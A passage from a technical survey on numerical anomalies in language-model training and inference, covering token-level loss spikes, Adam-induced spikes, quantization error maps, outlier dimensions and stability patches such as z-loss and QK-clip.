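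*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* examined individual tokens during fast spikes, in which the loss jumps and then recovers. The spikes were provoked by training small models at very high learning rates, with normalization layers without the usual learned gain. During a spike, a few tokens had losses above 100 nats and accounted for most of the rise.

The paper's next experiment tested whether masking these tokens would solve the problem. It trained a model with 162 million parameters and masked any token whose loss had a high robust z-score relative to the previous 256 steps. Masking as little as 0.2% of tokens removed the major spikes, but the model consistently learned less well. Masking is therefore a poor remedy, and it makes the training log misleading because the smoother loss curve suggests that training has improved.

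Skipping whole batches didn't work either. The software skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its recent level and restored the optimizer to its state one or two steps earlier, but more spikes soon followed. Adding learned gains to the normalization layers did remove the fast spikes in all five pairs of otherwise identical runs. The gains don't prevent slower "time-bomb" spikes, which rounding errors in the output layer help cause.

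These results suggest that the affected tokens reveal an existing instability. The main limitation is that the models were small and the conditions artificial. The learning rate in the masking test was about a thousand times the one K2-Horizon used for its largest model.

### The "Commandery" case

The same paper ranked a 162-million-parameter model's individual token predictions at the peak of a fast spike, using validation text, which the model does not train on. The worst prediction came after the text "the 50th Commemoration of that War.The Command". The next token was "ery", which completes "Commandery". The model's loss on it was 610 nats, or a probability of about 10⁻²⁶⁵.

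The researchers then replaced the last token of the context, "Command", with a comma and measured the loss on "ery" again.

| | Context ending in "Command" | Context ending in a comma |
|---|---|---|
| Highest logit | 782.05 ("ible") | 95.01 ("the") |
| Second-highest logit | 669.86 ("ments") | 94.12 ("in") |
| Standard deviation of all logits | 121.87 | 6.87 |
| Loss on "ery" | 610.0 nats | 12.7 nats |

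The loss was so high because softmax gave practically all the probability to "ible", whose logit was 112 above the second highest. When one token dominates like this, the loss is almost exactly the gap between its logit and the correct token's. The logit for "ery" must therefore have been about 172.

After the swap, the model's top predictions were ordinary words that could follow a comma. The remaining loss of 12.7 nats does not indicate a fault, because "ery" is a very unlikely continuation there. Changing tokens elsewhere in the passage, or replacing them with a space or an empty token, often restored normal values too.

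The failure may not be specific to the word "Command". The top five candidates were all word endings, and the second would have made "Commandments", so the output still reflected that the word was incomplete. But the logits had become far too spread out, and their relative values were also wrong, since dividing them all by 17.7 would restore the normal spread and still leave a loss of about 34 nats.

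The easy recovery also counts against a mechanism specific to one word. The paper found no consistent pattern in which tokens spiked or which changes stopped the spikes. Its experiment showed that the failure depends on context, but didn't identify the layer or component where the logits grew.

### Under-trained tokens

A model may also behave strangely on a token simply because the token hardly ever appeared in the training data, so the model never learned to handle it. This can happen because developers usually build the vocabulary before training, often from different text. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which came from GPT-2's vocabulary and made some later models produce bizarre answers.

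Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, give a way to find these tokens without the training data. If a token rarely appears in training, its input embedding, the vector with which it enters the residual stream, gets few updates and usually stays close to zero, so the method looks for embeddings close to zero. This test is unsuitable for models that use the same matrix for input and output. For those models, the method looks for tokens whose output vectors point in nearly the same direction as those of vocabulary entries known to be unused.

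The method then tests the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with prompts that ask the model to repeat a token. A token counts as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more. In OLMo, an open model, testing the whole vocabulary found 191 such tokens, 175 of them in that 2%.

In the models Land and Bartolo tested, under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The count depended heavily on how well the vocabulary matched the training data. GPT-J, which reused GPT-2's vocabulary, had 200 under-trained tokens, while GPT-NeoX, whose vocabulary came from its own training dataset, had 10.

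Checking for poorly trained tokens is useful before anyone spends time on a token-level anomaly, because it needs little more than the model's weights. But poorly trained tokens wouldn't explain every extreme loss. A probability of 1% corresponds to a loss of only 4.6 nats, and a loss in the hundreds also requires extreme logits. The "Commandery" prediction recovered when the context changed, which suggests that the loss came from the model's state at that moment rather than from a poorly trained "ery" token.

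### Spikes that come from the optimizer

A spike can even occur when there is no text at all. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, studied Adam, the optimizer from which most language-model training recipes derive. Adam adjusts its step size using a running average *v* of the squared gradient *g*:

*v*ₜ = β₂*v*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)*g*ₜ²

It then divides each update by the square root of *v*, so parameters with small gradients take relatively larger steps. According to Bai and colleagues, a spike develops as follows:

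1. As training goes well, the gradients shrink and *v* shrinks with them. The effective step size, which is the learning rate η divided by √*v*, therefore grows.
2. Once the step size passes a limit set by the curvature of the loss, the updates overshoot by more and more, and the gradients start to grow.
3. A larger *v* would now shorten the steps. But with β₂ at 0.999, *v* keeps 99.9% of its old value at each step, so it goes on falling for a while.
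4. The loss rises until the gradients are large enough to push *v* up. The steps then shorten and the loss recovers.

They demonstrated this on the function θ²/2, which has a single parameter and constant curvature. With Adam's usual momentum setting of 0.9, the theoretical limit on η/√*v* is 2 × 1.9/0.1 = 38. The loss spiked whenever the ratio reached about 38, regardless of the learning rate. Since this function involves no language or features, a spike alone is not evidence that a network has learned something new.

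The account also has some support in real models. When Bai and colleagues trained a 187-million-parameter language model on 100 billion tokens, lowering β₂ made spikes less frequent. However, K2-Horizon's models still spiked with a β₂ of 0.95, which makes *v* respond within about 20 steps instead of 1,000. Bai and colleagues proved their theory only for the one-parameter case, and they expect the optimizer and the shape of the loss to act together in large models.

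Their results also suggest logging the gradient norm for each layer. In the 187-million-parameter model, the gradients in certain layers became unusually small before a spike. A single norm for the whole network, like the one in K2-Horizon's analysis, could easily hide this. Per-layer logging would add little overhead and might give an earlier warning.

### Changes hidden in a smooth curve

A model can also change sharply without a loss spike. About 20,000 steps into a later stage of training, the 3.7B model in *K2-Horizon* lost about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and 15 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The training loss did not spike, and both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint. The cause is unknown, but it may have been just a temporary change in how the model formatted its answers.

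Kangaslahti and colleagues argue that hidden improvements are common. If a model learns many skills abruptly at different times, the separate drops add up to a smooth curve. Looking at each token's loss helps, but one token may depend on several skills. Their method, POLCA, therefore divides up the loss by token and by direction of movement in parameter space:

1. Choose the directions. At regular checkpoints, the method finds the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, excluding directions it has already chosen. It later drops any along which the average loss rose over training.
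2. Calculate how much of each token's change in loss came from movement along each direction.
3. Add up these changes over time, then group tokens whose curves have a similar shape.

For token *x*, direction *b* and parameters θ, the contribution in step 2 is approximately

⟨*b*, ∇*L*(*x*; θₜ)⟩ × ⟨*b*, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩

plus a small correction for curvature. The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along *b*, and the second is how far training moved the parameters that way. For example, a slope of −2 and a movement of 0.01 lower the loss by 0.02 nats. If movement in another direction raises it by 0.02 nats, the token's total loss stays flat and its loss curve shows nothing.

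The researchers tested POLCA on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers, to see whether the method would discover the skill of carrying (adding a 1 from the previous column) without being told about it. In the results below, the first column shows the highest share of carrying tokens in any group, and the second shows the share of groups whose biggest change came after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat.

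| Basis for grouping tokens | Highest share of carrying tokens | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss of each token | 51.4% | 0% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 97.3% | 35.5% |

Roughly half of random additions involve a carry into a given column, so the groups based on total loss were no better than chance. Random directions, used as a control, worked almost as well for identifying carrying, so much of that success comes from splitting up the loss at all, and perhaps from having many groups to choose the best from. Using high-curvature directions made a much bigger difference to the number of late changes. But a breakthrough is defined as the point where a curve accelerates most, with no minimum size, so some of the 35.5% may be minor.

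For a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions left after filtering had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of predictions of "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. Along another direction, loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them but rose for similar phrases in lists. Grouping by total loss revealed breakthroughs only very early in training.

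POLCA shows which tokens improved together, and along which direction in the parameters. It doesn't show which heads or MLPs produce the improvement, so finding a mechanism would still take interventions. It also requires frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute, and it has been tried only on small models.

### What a token-level spike can show

If a token's loss is still extreme when the parameters are frozen and the optimizer isn't running, the network is computing something unusual from that text. The "Commandery" loss is an example, since the researchers measured it at a fixed point in training. They could next copy internal vectors from the forward pass with the comma into the one with "Command", one layer at a time, and see where the logits return to normal. If a single head or MLP were responsible, the researchers would have found a mechanism behind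 the spike. If the logits recovered only gradually across many layers, a general growth in scale would be more likely.

Researchers need different experiments to find out why training brought the network to that state at that step. They could rerun the same batches from the same checkpoint with a lower β₂ or a smaller learning rate. If the spike disappeared, they would know that the original optimizer settings were necessary for it. The list of affected tokens would then show where the model was fragile, but not what had made it unstable.

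Researchers can also run the finished model on the same text. If a component still produces extreme values, it is worth explaining as part of how the model works. If it no longer does, an explanation might help engineers prevent spikes but would reveal little about the model people use. Many spikes may leave no such behaviour in the finished model, since half of those in the first phase of K2-Horizon's largest model ended within four steps.

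## Maps of quantization error

Quantization error maps help locate quantization failures. These failures occur in the finished model, whereas a loss spike may leave no trace there. Work on 8-bit inference drew wide attention to outlier dimensions in 2022, and people who compress open models now publish many error maps.

### How one value can spoil the rest

Absolute-maximum quantization is a simple way to store numbers in 8 bits. It places 255 evenly spaced levels, numbered −127 to 127, across a range that the largest entry determines:

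step = max|*x*| / 127

*q* = round(*x* / step)

restored value = *q* × step

In a blog post, Tim Dettmers, then a researcher at the University of Washington, gives the example of a vector with nine small entries and one of −67. The largest of the small entries in magnitude is −2.11, which would give a quantization step of about 0.017. The −67 raises the step to about 0.53.

| Original value | Restored, without −67 in the vector | Restored, with −67 in the vector |
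|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| −0.23 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.53 |
| −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.53 |
| −0.29 | −0.28 | −0.53 |
| 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| −0.53 | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| −2.11 | −2.11 | −2.11 |

The nine small entries collapse to four different values, and their average error rises from 0.003 to 0.14.

Engineers can limit the damage by using more than one step size. If *X* has one row of activations per token and *W* is a weight matrix, each output is a sum over channels *i*, which are the coordinates of the vectors passing through the network:

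(*XW*)ₜⱼ = Σᵢ *X*ₜᵢ*W*ᵢⱼ

The software can use a different step for each token *t* and each output *j*, because it can multiply the sum by both steps afterward. It can't use a separate step for each channel in this way, because the sum adds the channels together. A large value in one token's row therefore increases the error only for that token, but a channel that is large in nearly every row increases it for nearly every token.

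### Outlier dimensions in LLM.int8()

Large transformers have channels of this kind. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports about 150,000 outliers per 2,048-token sequence in a model with 6.7 billion parameters, all in six dimensions. The paper's method multiplies any dimension containing a value of 6 or more in 16 bits, and the other 99.9% of values in 8 bits. The table shows perplexity on web text.

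| Method | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| 8-bit, one step per matrix | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| 8-bit, separate steps by token and output | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| LLM.int8() | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

With ordinary 8-bit methods, the 13-billion-parameter model did worse than the 6.7-billion one. Keeping a handful of dimensions in 16 bits eliminated the degradation. The smallest model also degraded badly, though only one of its dimensions met the paper's definition of an outlier. Outliers that span every layer therefore can't be the only source of error.

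Dettmers and colleagues counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% of token positions. They chose 6 because protecting entries that large was enough to stop the loss of quality, so the definition came from an engineering test.

Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers jumped from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions from 35% to 75%. The increase is smooth when the same data are plotted against perplexity instead of size. This suggests that outliers depend on how well a model predicts text, not just on its size.

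The paper also ran two checks worth repeating when following up an anomaly. To rule out a software bug, it checked models that OpenAI, Meta and EleutherAI had trained with three different frameworks. To test whether the outliers mattered, it set them to zero. Removing at most seven outlier dimensions this way raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, compared with 0.1% for seven random dimensions.

Outliers, like attention sinks, had been reported earlier. Dettmers and colleagues cite 2021 work by Kovaleva and colleagues that attributed outliers in BERT to its normalization layers.

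### How engineers make an error map

The usual procedure compares a full-precision model with a partly quantized copy:

1. Run the full-precision model on sample text and save its activations and next-token probabilities.
2. Reduce the precision of one part, such as a weight matrix or one layer's KV cache.
3. Run the same text again and calculate the reconstruction error, usually the mean squared difference between that part's old and new values.
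4. Compare the two models' next-token probabilities.
5. Restore the part and move on to the next one.

For step 4, engineers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the full-precision model gives token *v* probability *P*(*v*) and the quantized model gives it *Q*(*v*), then

KL = Σᵥ *P*(*v*) ln(*P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*))

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Suppose quantization changes the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence is then 0.02 nats. If the text continues with "dog", the loss on that token falls from 1.20 to 0.92, so the damage would look like an improvement in perplexity.

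Many public maps come from the community around llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary computers. Its users calculate an importance matrix, which records how strongly each channel is active on a set of calibration texts. They then weight the error in each weight *w*ᵢ by the mean squared activation *m*ᵢ that it multiplies:

weighted error = Σᵢ *m*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *ŵ*ᵢ)²

jvoltci reports in *gguf and imatrix* that this takes about five minutes. EAddario (2025) contributed code to llama.cpp that estimates the error of every weight matrix in every available format, then chooses the combination with the lowest total error for a given file size. These estimates form an error map of the whole model, though users may only ever look at the compressed file.

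Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, has released one of the largest collections. Its *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks* (2026) reports tests of 121 configurations of a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with over 9 terabytes of published files. The model combines attention with state-space layers, which carry information forward in a state of fixed size. Reducing those layers' output matrices to 2 bits greatly increased the KL divergence and saved hardly any space. Most of the MLP weights tolerated 3 bits.

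Averages also hide large errors on a few tokens here. In one 4-bit version of that model, the mean KL divergence was 0.014 nats, but one token in a thousand exceeded 0.41 and the worst reached 5.9. Researchers looking for unusual mechanisms should start with those tokens, which they can find only from per-token values.

Other maps cover different parts of a model. A post by Unsloth plots weight and activation errors for each layer of two vision-language models, and the plot for one of them shows a single large spike in the image encoder. The data file for dlab-cmu's *SF map*, on Hugging Face, lists the KL divergence for each weight matrix of Qwen3.8-27B and the measured KV-cache error for each full-attention layer.

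Maps can also compare quantization error across texts. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much quantizing weights to 3 or 4 bits increased the loss on 10,000 web documents. Different quantization methods tended to fail on the same documents, with an average correlation of 0.82 across 50 pairs of methods. Much of the error pattern must therefore come from the original model and the text, so it is a reasonable subject for interpretability.

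### How large activations get in recent models

The models in *LLM.int8()* are now old, and size has turned out to be a poor guide to how extreme activations become. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 27 versions of open models on the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens, and recorded the largest absolute value anywhere in each network. These six are all of similar size:

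| Model | Type | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Dense | 30,848 |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 35,328 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 1,512 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Dense | about 1,850 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 132 |
| Gemma3-27B-it | Dense | 696,320 |

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of many alternative MLPs, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters for every token. The two mixture-of-experts models had peaks 23 and 14 times lower than their dense counterparts. But these are only two pairs, and the models in each pair may also have differed in their training.

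Google's Gemma3-27B-it had the highest peak by far. BF16 can represent only every 4,096th number at that size, so a layer that added 1,000 to the peak coordinate would not change it. Alibaba sharply reduced its models' peaks between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. Longer training seems to raise peaks, since in one model family the peak rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion.

In 22 of the 24 models in the main comparison, the largest value was in the residual stream. However, a single maximum doesn't distinguish an outlier dimension, which is large on most tokens, from a massive activation, which occurs on only a few.

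Chen and colleagues also measured 8-bit quantization error in eight models, at the layer with the highest peak. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, which had the least error, the signal was about 800 times as strong as the error. In most models with medium or high peaks, it was only 10 to 25 times as strong. Two other Qwen3.5 models also had low peaks but much more error than the 0.8B, so peak height alone doesn't determine a layer's quantization error.

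### What the outliers may do

Dettmers guessed in his blog post that models use outlier dimensions to remove features they don't need. Suppose one coordinate is always near −60. If a neuron in the next MLP gives this coordinate a weight of 1, the coordinate lowers the neuron's input by about 60, and the activation function outputs roughly zero. If every layer uses the same coordinate for this purpose, a large value is always available there. Dettmers cautioned that he hadn't been able to verify these ideas as robustly as the paper's results.

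By that account, later weights read the outlier directly. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue instead that outliers work indirectly, by enlarging the divisor that all entries share in normalization. For a residual-stream vector *h* with root mean square RMS(*h*) and learned gains γ, the result is

*y*ᵢ = γᵢ*h*ᵢ / RMS(*h*)

If the outlier's own gain is close to zero, the next module barely sees the outlier, only its effect on the rest.

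Qiu and colleagues prove a bound for this. Let *r* be the outlier's size as a fraction of the length of *h*, and let its gain be at most ε times the largest gain, γ_max. Then

RMS(*y*) ≤ γ_max √(1 − *r*² + ε²*r*²)

When ε is tiny, the limit is 44% of γ_max at *r* = 0.9 and 14% at *r* = 0.99. The model can therefore adjust one coordinate to control how strongly a token's whole vector enters the next module. An attention sink rescales a head's output in a similar way through softmax, which is why Qiu and colleagues call outlier dimensions "residual sinks".

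The learned gains fit this account. In a mixture-of-experts model with 24.6 billion parameters, dimension 304 was large on nearly every token. Its gain fell as low as 0.004, while most gains were close to 1. An entry of 1,000 among 4,095 entries of 1 is still about 64 after the division, but a gain of 0.004 reduces it to 0.26.

These gains make Dettmers's guess less plausible for this model, but the older models may work differently. *LLM.int8()* reports large values at the inputs to weight matrices, and a tiny gain would have suppressed those values before they reached the matrices.

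Qiu and colleagues then trained 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens each, changing the outliers or the normalization:

| Change | Largest activation | Final loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Residual stream clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Residual stream clipped at 100 | | diverged |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function of each entry | 73 | 2.216 |
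| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, residual stream clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention, extra learned gain before normalization | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention, learned gate after normalization | 430 | 1.951 |

Clipping at 100 made training diverge in the standard model. With gated attention, which already removes most attention sinks and massive activations, even clipping at 10 increased the loss by only 0.003 nats. Disrupting attention therefore seems to cause most of the instability, and outlier dimensions on their own seem to matter less during training. This is consistent with the huge damage reported in *LLM.int8()*, because Dettmers and colleagues removed outliers from models that had already learned to depend on them.

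The last row is the best evidence that models use outliers to rescale their other features. If they do, a gate that does the rescaling should make outliers less necessary. With the gate, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430, and the loss was slightly lower. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, the gate also raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8.

The result for replacing normalization is harder to interpret. The model with this replacement trained successfully only at about a ninth of the usual learning rate, and its loss was 0.25 nats higher. But when Sun and colleagues made a similar replacement in their 7-billion-parameter models, perplexity was as good as before. The damage may therefore depend on the training recipe, and the word "essential" in Qiu and colleagues' subtitle is too strong. Qiu and colleagues also say they don't know why rescaling helps training.

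Chang and colleagues provide independent support, because they were trying to explain an error map. They found that documents with large activations tended to have smaller errors from quantized weights, the opposite of what they expected. In Llama3-70B, the size of the final layer's residual vectors correlated at about −0.80 with the error from 3-bit weights. The documents with large errors had weaker outliers, so normalization divided their vectors by less. This left the ordinary entries larger, which amplified the errors in the weights they multiplied.

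Outliers increase quantization error when engineers quantize activations, because they stretch the range that the quantized values must cover. When engineers quantize only the weights, the same outliers can reduce the error by shrinking the other values.

### Where the maps mislead

A part of the network can have a small quantization error and still be vital. In *KVSink*, Su and Yuan (2025) quantized the keys of Llama-2-7B to 4 bits. When they set the range separately for each token, the mean squared error, multiplied by 100, was 0.07 for groups of values from attention sinks and 1.38 for the rest. Sinks have keys of small magnitude, so their errors are small in absolute terms, and a map ranked by error would make sinks look like the safest tokens to compress.

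With a fixed range calculated in advance, the result was the opposite, and leaving out the sinks reduced the overall error from 86.73 to 16.39. The sinks also affected the model's predictions. In a 2-bit version of Llama-2-13B, storing the keys and values of five predicted sink tokens in full precision lowered perplexity from 16.26 to 5.10, compared with 4.57 for the 16-bit cache. The original method already protected the first token, so the improvement came from finding sinks elsewhere.

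An error may start in a different place from where it appears. Chang and colleagues read off predictions at each layer and found that, in one model, the quantized version clearly departed from the original only from layer 33 onwards. Restoring the later layers' weights to 16 bits hardly helped, but copying in the full-precision outputs of the MLP gates, which control how much each hidden unit contributes, lowered perplexity substantially. Errors had built up in the activations over many layers, and Chang and colleagues could tell which ones mattered only by intervening.

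Measured quantization error also depends on the calibration and test data. Unsloth warns that a compressed model can score well on Wikipedia text because its importance matrix came from similar text. It cites a case where one of its own files beat a larger competing file on coding and knowledge tests despite worse perplexity and KL divergence. Unsloth has an interest in that conclusion, but localbench's *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark* also reports that the test data matter. It says a common 4-bit format typically has a KL divergence of 0.01–0.03 on short Wikipedia passages, and higher values on realistic inputs of up to 30,000 tokens.

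Two tools can flag different weights in the same model. The post *measuring model quantisation quality with kl divergence* (2026) compares two tools that give extra bits to selected weights in Qwen 3.6. One chose attention at every fourth layer, among other places, while the other chose 73 state-space matrices and 32 MLP matrices. The first tool's file took more memory than a plain 6-bit version and had about twice the KL divergence. Either tool's choices may therefore reflect its assumptions rather than which components are important.

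Rotation can remove the signal altogether. If *R* is a rotation matrix, its transpose *R*ᵀ undoes it, so

(*XR*)(*R*ᵀ*W*) = *XW*

The rotation spreads each outlier over many channels without changing the unquantized model's output. A suitable rotation of a 4,096-entry vector turns a lone value of 1,000 into 4,096 values of about ±16, which are much easier to quantize. An error map of the rotated model may therefore show nothing unusual, even though the underlying computation is the same. Anthropic later investigated why outliers line up with single coordinates, which isn't obvious.

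Changes to the architecture can hide the mechanism in a similar way. The extra gain in Qiu and colleagues' experiments enlarges selected coordinates just before the division in the normalization layer, so the residual stream no longer needs extreme values. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, the gain cut the largest activation from 1,960 to 988. But with 4-bit weights and activations, the average benchmark score fell by 2.8 points, compared with 1.5 without the gain. The rescaling was still happening inside the normalization layer, which a map of the residual stream doesn't cover.

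Researchers may also disagree about whether a model has extreme activations. Qiu and colleagues report that massive activations disappear in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which have learned sinks. Chen and colleagues measured values of about 43,000 in the 20-billion-parameter version and classified them as massive activations. There are two possible explanations: Qiu and colleagues averaged over layers in their plots, which could hide values that occur in only some layers, or they may have tested the larger version. Recording the maximum for each layer and token, along with the model version, would show which explanation is right.

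## Numerical-stability patches

When a training run diverges, developers often limit some quantity inside the network, and they tend to keep the limit in later models. Each of these stability patches is therefore evidence that the quantity might otherwise grow until training fails, whereas an error map shows which values are large in a finished model.

### Five common patches

In the formulas below, *z* stands for the output logits, *q* and *k* for a query and a key with *d* entries each, and *S*_max for the largest attention score in a head.

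| Patch | Formula | What it limits | Failure that prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-loss | Add λ(ln *Z*)² to the loss, where *Z* = Σᵢ exp(*z*ᵢ) | The overall level of the output logits | Output logits that diverged in large models such as Google's PaLM |
| QK-norm | score = norm(*q*) · norm(*k*) / √*d* | Every attention score | Attention scores that kept growing in very large transformers |
| Logit soft-capping | *z*′ = *c* tanh(*z*/*c*) | Each logit, to between −*c* and *c* | The same growth in logits |
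| QK-clip | Multiply the query and key weights by √γ, where γ = min(1, τ/*S*_max) | The largest score in each head | Scores that climbed steadily under a newer optimizer, Muon |
| SwiGLU clamping | *u*′ = *u* limited to [−10, 10]; *g*′ = min(*g*, 10) | The two factors that an MLP multiplies together | Loss spikes tied to outliers in mixture-of-experts layers |

*Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) traces z-loss to Google's Mesh TensorFlow library in 2018. Developers often set the penalty's coefficient, λ, to 0.0001. The penalty's slope with respect to token *i*'s logit is 2λ(ln *Z*)*p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the token's probability. These slopes sum to 2λ ln *Z* over the vocabulary, so the penalty pulls the logits' shared level towards the point where ln *Z* is zero. The ordinary loss does not control that level.

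QK-norm limits attention scores by rescaling each query and key vector to a root mean square of 1, which gives a vector of *d* entries a length of √*d*. The dot product of two such vectors can't exceed *d*, so the score, which is the dot product divided by √*d*, can't exceed √*d*. For heads with 128 entries the limit is 11.3, unless learned gains raise it. Soft-capping barely changes small values but limits large ones. With a cap of 30, a logit of 10 becomes 9.6 and a logit of 1,000 becomes 30.

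QK-clip acts on the weights after each optimizer step. If the threshold is 100 and a head's largest score is 400, γ is 100/400, or 0.25, so the software halves the query and key weights and every score in the head falls to a quarter. Moonshot AI used this patch for its Kimi K2 model to address what *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) calls a "MaxLogit explosion", in which the largest score often rises almost linearly until attention becomes too sharply peaked and gradients spike. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) gives the original thresholds as 30 and 100, and *DriveZero* (2026) uses 1,000 in a model for self-driving cars. This wide range suggests that developers choose the threshold by trial and that it doesn't mark a natural boundary.

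A SwiGLU MLP passes *g* through a smooth activation function to get a gate, then multiplies the gate by a linear component *u*. With both limits in place, no product can exceed about 100.

A patch can also help detect bugs. *PLaMo-100B* (2024) describes a Japanese language model whose developers weren't sure that z-loss stabilized training. But they found that when a bug affected a run, the z-loss value often changed more than other losses or test scores did. Patches can introduce anomalies too. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the open model OLMo 2, describes two implementations of z-loss that computed the same penalty but different gradients. The developers saw no effect on the loss or on test scores, but they still went back to the point where the runs diverged and retrained from there.

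### Time-bomb spikes

The best-explained of these failures is the one that z-loss prevents. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, from October 2026, gives the name "time-bomb spikes" to slow rises in the loss that begin after long, apparently healthy training and never recover. They differ from the fast spikes that learned normalization gains removed. The explanation has four steps:

1. **The gradient leaves the average alone.** The slope of the loss for each logit is the token's predicted probability minus 1 if it is the correct token, or minus 0 if it isn't. These slopes add up to zero, so plain gradient descent can't move the average of the output layer's vectors.
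2. **Adam moves it.** Adam divides each gradient by the typical size of its recent values, which depends on how common the token is. Suppose three tokens have gradients of 0.6, −0.3 and −0.3, with typical sizes of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. After the division they are 1, −3 and −3, which add up to −5. Over many steps, the average output vector drifts, and the average logit drifts with it.
3. **In exact arithmetic, the drift is harmless.** It adds the same number to every logit, and softmax ignores a shared shift.
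4. **In BF16, the drift erases real differences.** Between 256 and 512, the numbers that BF16 can represent lie 2 apart. Logits of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. If both drift up by 300, they should be 300 and 301, but BF16 rounds both to 300 and the probabilities become 0.5 and 0.5.

Subtracting the largest logit before softmax, a standard precaution, doesn't help because rounding has already erased the difference between the logits. The error depends on the size of the average logit relative to the spread of the logits. In the paper's runs, rounding error as a share of the spread rose with this ratio at both BF16 settings and all the learning rates tested.

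To test the explanation, the researchers trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens. That is about 570 tokens per parameter, or 28 times the amount usually considered compute-optimal. They varied only the precision of the output layer. "Mixed" precision, the usual setting, stores weights in FP32 and converts them to BF16 for multiplication. The table shows how many of the five runs at each setting failed.

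| Output layer | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | | | | | 0 of 5 |
| BF16 mixed | | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| BF16 throughout | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The logits also grew in the FP32 runs, but those runs stayed stable, so the failure required low precision as well as logit growth.

The researchers then compared three patches. Z-loss changes the loss, and μ-centering subtracts the average output vector from every output vector after each step. The third patch replaces Adam in the output layer with gradient descent with momentum, which avoids the drift because it doesn't rescale each gradient separately. Each patch prevented the failure in all five runs and kept the rounding error of the logits bounded, whereas without a patch the error grew by orders of magnitude.

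In exact arithmetic and without weight decay, μ-centering changes neither the predictions nor the gradients, so it can only have helped by reducing numerical error.

In another experiment, the researchers used a corrected loss calculation that rounds its gradients more accurately but doesn't stop the drift. At mixed precision, none of the five runs failed, even though the logits and their rounding error kept growing. With BF16 throughout, all five still failed, but later. This complicates the account, because errors in the logits can evidently build up for a long time without ending a run, and errors in the loss gradient seem to contribute to the failure. The researchers caution that the findings may not fully apply to spikes in larger models because they used unusually high learning rates.

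Google engineers had already written down much of the explanation in a code comment in T5X (2023), the company's open-source training library. The comment lists two uses for z-loss, the first of which is to keep logits from drifting so far from zero that they cause "unacceptable roundoff errors in bfloat16". Felix and Tobias Stollenwerk traced the drift to Adam in 2025, and the 2026 paper added controlled tests of the role of precision. A researcher searching the code for patches could have found the numerical hypothesis three years before that paper.

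### Rounding errors in FlashAttention

FlashAttention, a widely used program, computes attention in blocks to avoid storing the full matrix of attention weights. For more than two years, users reported that GPT-2 models trained with it in BF16 could suddenly diverge after several thousand steps. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, recorded the order of the batches in a failing run and replayed it to narrow down the cause. The failure still occurred when only the second layer used FlashAttention, and computing the outputs of six attention heads in FP32 was enough to prevent it.

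They describe the following chain:

1. If several tokens tie for the highest score, the software gives each of them a weight of exactly 1 before normalizing.
2. In some coordinates, most of the value vectors' entries are negative. When the software adds them at full weight, BF16 tends to round the total away from zero. In one example, a sum of −4.704 became −4.719.
3. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, multiplies the head's output by its gradient to obtain a correction term δ for each token. The gradient is also negative in those coordinates, so the error in δ is usually positive.
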